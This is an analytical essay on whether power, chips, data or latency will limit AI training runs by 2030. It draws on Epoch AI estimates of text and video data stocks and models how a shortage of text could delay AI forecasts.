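| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Main uncertainty |
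|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Whether one developer can get 2 or 45 gigawatts |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Whether the run can use the equivalent of 20 million or 400 million NVIDIA H100s |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | How useful images and video are, and how much of the data is good enough |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | How many tokens a model can process at once |

Latency is a limit because a model has to finish one batch of text before it starts the next, and each batch takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share the work.

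Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible and that power would be the first limit to stop them growing. Data has by far the widest range, from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. (The compute figures in the table match the slightly different range of 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion that appears elsewhere in the same report.)

The range is that wide mostly because it counts images and video as text. Epoch AI starts with about 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web and expects this to grow 50% by 2030. It then adds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video.

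The estimate converts images into text tokens using an efficient encoder that turns a small picture into 32 codes. Each code is one of 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits. A typical text token is one of about 65,000, or 16 bits, so the picture is equivalent to 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens. At 22 tokens for each image and each second of video, images and video come to about 440 trillion tokens. Audio adds 50 to 100 trillion more.

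These central figures roughly double the amount of data. At 20 tokens per parameter, twice the data supports a training run with four times the compute. Epoch AI is more optimistic, with up to three times the data and ten times the compute, but its own central figures give a smaller increase.

The number of tokens to count for each image or second of video is also very uncertain. Epoch AI considers anything from 2 to 290 plausible. Using its central value, it estimates 220 trillion tokens for video, a sixth of the estimate that Villalobos and colleagues published two months earlier, in June 2024.

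The top of the range combines several generous assumptions:

- The indexed web has 2 quadrillion tokens of text.
- There are 40 trillion images and seconds of video, worth 100 tokens each, which adds 4 quadrillion.
- The total of 6 quadrillion doubles by 2030, and filters remove 80% of it, which leaves 2.4 quadrillion.
- Developers train on the result ten times, for a total of about 20 quadrillion after rounding.

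The last step counts a tenth pass over the same text as if it were fresh data. Even under the more generous repetition formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, ten passes are worth only about as much as eight passes' worth of fresh data.

Developers could record far more video than people have put online. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the 7 billion camera sensors made in 2020 could film 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds in a year, about 20,000 times the amount of video in Epoch AI's estimate. They also put the data from astronomy and genomics at about 10¹⁸ tokens, but much of it is redundant or noisy, and nobody knows how much a language model would learn from it. Raw data is plentiful, but it would help only if a model learned to reason or write better from film of a street or the genome of a plant, and Epoch AI notes that research on this is scarce.

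If models can't also train on images, video or generated text, the supply of text could limit training runs more than the supply of chips. A compute-optimal run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens. The central estimate of the effective stock of text in late 2030 is 490 trillion tokens, enough for a run of about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is below the entire range that chips would allow, but above the bottom of the range that power would allow.

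Developers can also raise the limits on power and chips by spending money more easily than they can raise the limit on text, because similar spending would not make people write several times as much. Epoch AI estimates that developers could add large amounts of gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to, and that the power infrastructure for a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips.

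### How far would the dates move?

Many forecasts of AI progress start from compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, for example, projects compute first and then extrapolates the relationship between compute and test results. It treats data mainly as a possible obstacle to using the compute. It says that training runs could use up all public human text before 2030, but that the problem of finding enough data "should be surmountable" with images, video and generated text.

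The refitted loss formula shows how much such a forecast depends on that judgment. Suppose a developer in 2030 has 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP but less text than a compute-optimal run needs, and trains a larger model to compensate. The table gives the smaller amount of compute that would reach the same loss if text were plentiful. The delay is how long compute, growing fivefold a year, would take to make up the difference.

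| Effective text (trillions of tokens) | What it assumes | Model size compared with plentiful text | Equivalent run (FLOP) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 820 | Enough text | 1× | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | None |
| 490 | Central estimate for late 2030 | 1.7× | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 3 weeks |
| 240 | Repetition only doubles the usable text | 3.4× | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 4 months |
| 100 | Very strict filters | 8× | 5 × 10²⁸ | 10 months |
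| 36 | No more text than Qwen3 had, and no gain from repetition | 23× | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 21 months |

In the central case, a shortage of text hardly changes the forecast for 2030, because the loss is not very sensitive to how compute is split between model size and text. Even if developers could never use more text than the largest disclosed training set contains, the models of 2030 would be less than two years behind where they would otherwise be.

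The delays in the table are somewhat too short because they leave out the extra computation needed to train on repeated text. If developers need six to eight passes over their text to get four times as many effective tokens, the model has to process 1.5 to 2 tokens for each effective one. This raises the delay in the central case from three weeks to between three and five months.

The larger models would also cost more to run. With 100 trillion tokens, a developer would have to serve customers with a model eight times as large as one trained on plentiful text. A shortage of text might therefore limit the use of AI before it limits what the best models can do, since small, heavily overtrained models need the most text for their size.

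Forecasts for the years after the crossing are more sensitive to a shortage of text. The next table shows how long developers would take to reach a milestone that would need a given multiple of the compute used at the crossing. It assumes that compute grows fivefold a year, and compares plentiful text with a fixed effective stock.

| Compute needed, relative to the crossing | Years with plentiful text | Years with fixed text |
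|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 20× | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 50× | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| 100× | 2.9 | Never |

If the crossing came at the end of 2030, a forecast based only on compute would put the tenfold milestone in mid-2032, and a fixed supply of text would delay it by six months. The same forecast would put the fiftyfold milestone in mid-2033, but the fixed supply would delay it until the end of 2037. Compute is unlikely to grow fivefold a year for that long, so the delay could be longer. New writing, better training methods and generated text would all shorten the delay.

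Forecasters can therefore mostly ignore the supply of text if they expect a milestone before 2030, but they need to consider it if they expect the milestone in the mid-2030s. Later dates are uncertain for other reasons too. *AI in 2030* gives no date for AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled person, because nobody knows how much more compute that would take or whether it would also need new methods.

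In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall the scaling of AI, according to Villalobos and colleagues. His estimate, like the later claims by Ilya Sutskever and Oriol Vinyals, is an opinion rather than a measurement of the data supply.

### Progress without more human text

Models have kept improving since April 2025, although no developer has disclosed a larger text training set in that time. This is some evidence that progress depends less on new human text than it did when Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula. Reinforcement learning may explain the change, since developers can use it to turn compute into training data. *AI in 2030* credits reinforcement learning with breakthrough results on several benchmarks and concludes that compute could keep growing even if the supply of human-made data grew much more slowly.

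Generating training text takes extra compute, but perhaps not a prohibitive amount. Epoch AI considers a developer who uses one model to write training text for a successor that will be trained with ten times as much compute. It had earlier found that when a model reasons step by step, its answers are about as good as those of a model trained with ten times as much compute, but take ten times as much compute to produce as they would without that reasoning. By reasoning step by step, the existing model might therefore write text good enough to train its successor.

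If both models are compute-optimal, the existing one has about a third as many parameters as its successor, N/√10. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter, so writing D tokens with ten times the usual effort takes

2 × 10 × (N/√10) × D ≈ 6.3 × N × D

operations. Training the new model on them takes 6 × N × D, so the total compute roughly doubles. At fivefold growth a year, this would delay progress by about five months each time, which is much less than the delays in the last rows of the table for fixed text.

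Epoch AI calls this estimate very speculative. The estimate assumes that step-by-step reasoning improves ordinary prose as much as it improves answers to test questions, and that the second model learns as much from generated text as from human text of the same quality. A developer also has to tell good output from bad. If the checks are imperfect, extra attempts eventually stop raising the quality. Using a lot of compute to generate data worked for DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, whose developers used about 100 times as much compute to simulate games as to train the model. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so the developers could check each result reliably.

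The recent gains may therefore be concentrated in fields where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. Benchmarks also tend to cover these fields, because questions with definite answers are much easier to grade. Average benchmark scores could rise quickly even if progress in history, law or fiction depended on human text as much as before.

*AI in 2030* acknowledges that the benefits of generated data may not be broad or lasting. It cites early research that compared reinforcement learning with training on a larger model's output. The results suggest that a model may not learn important new abilities from its own output. If so, developers would need outside information to teach a model anything it can't already do at least occasionally.

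Epoch AI was more hopeful in 2024. It argued that judging prose is also easier than writing it, since a reviewer can assess a research paper much faster than anyone can write one. It added that language models could already judge some kinds of text about as well as people. If so, developers could filter generated essays much as they filter generated code, though less reliably.

A third possibility is that the best models did use more human text, in training sets whose sizes aren't public. Open models are better evidence, and DeepSeek more than doubled its training text between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which suggests that its developers still found more text worth training on.

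What developers spend money on also suggests what limits them. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and they expected this to reverse if data became the main limit. Known payments for text are still small by comparison. Even Anthropic's $1.5 billion book settlement is less than 1% of the $200 billion that *AI in 2030* projects for the computing cluster behind a leading model in 2030.
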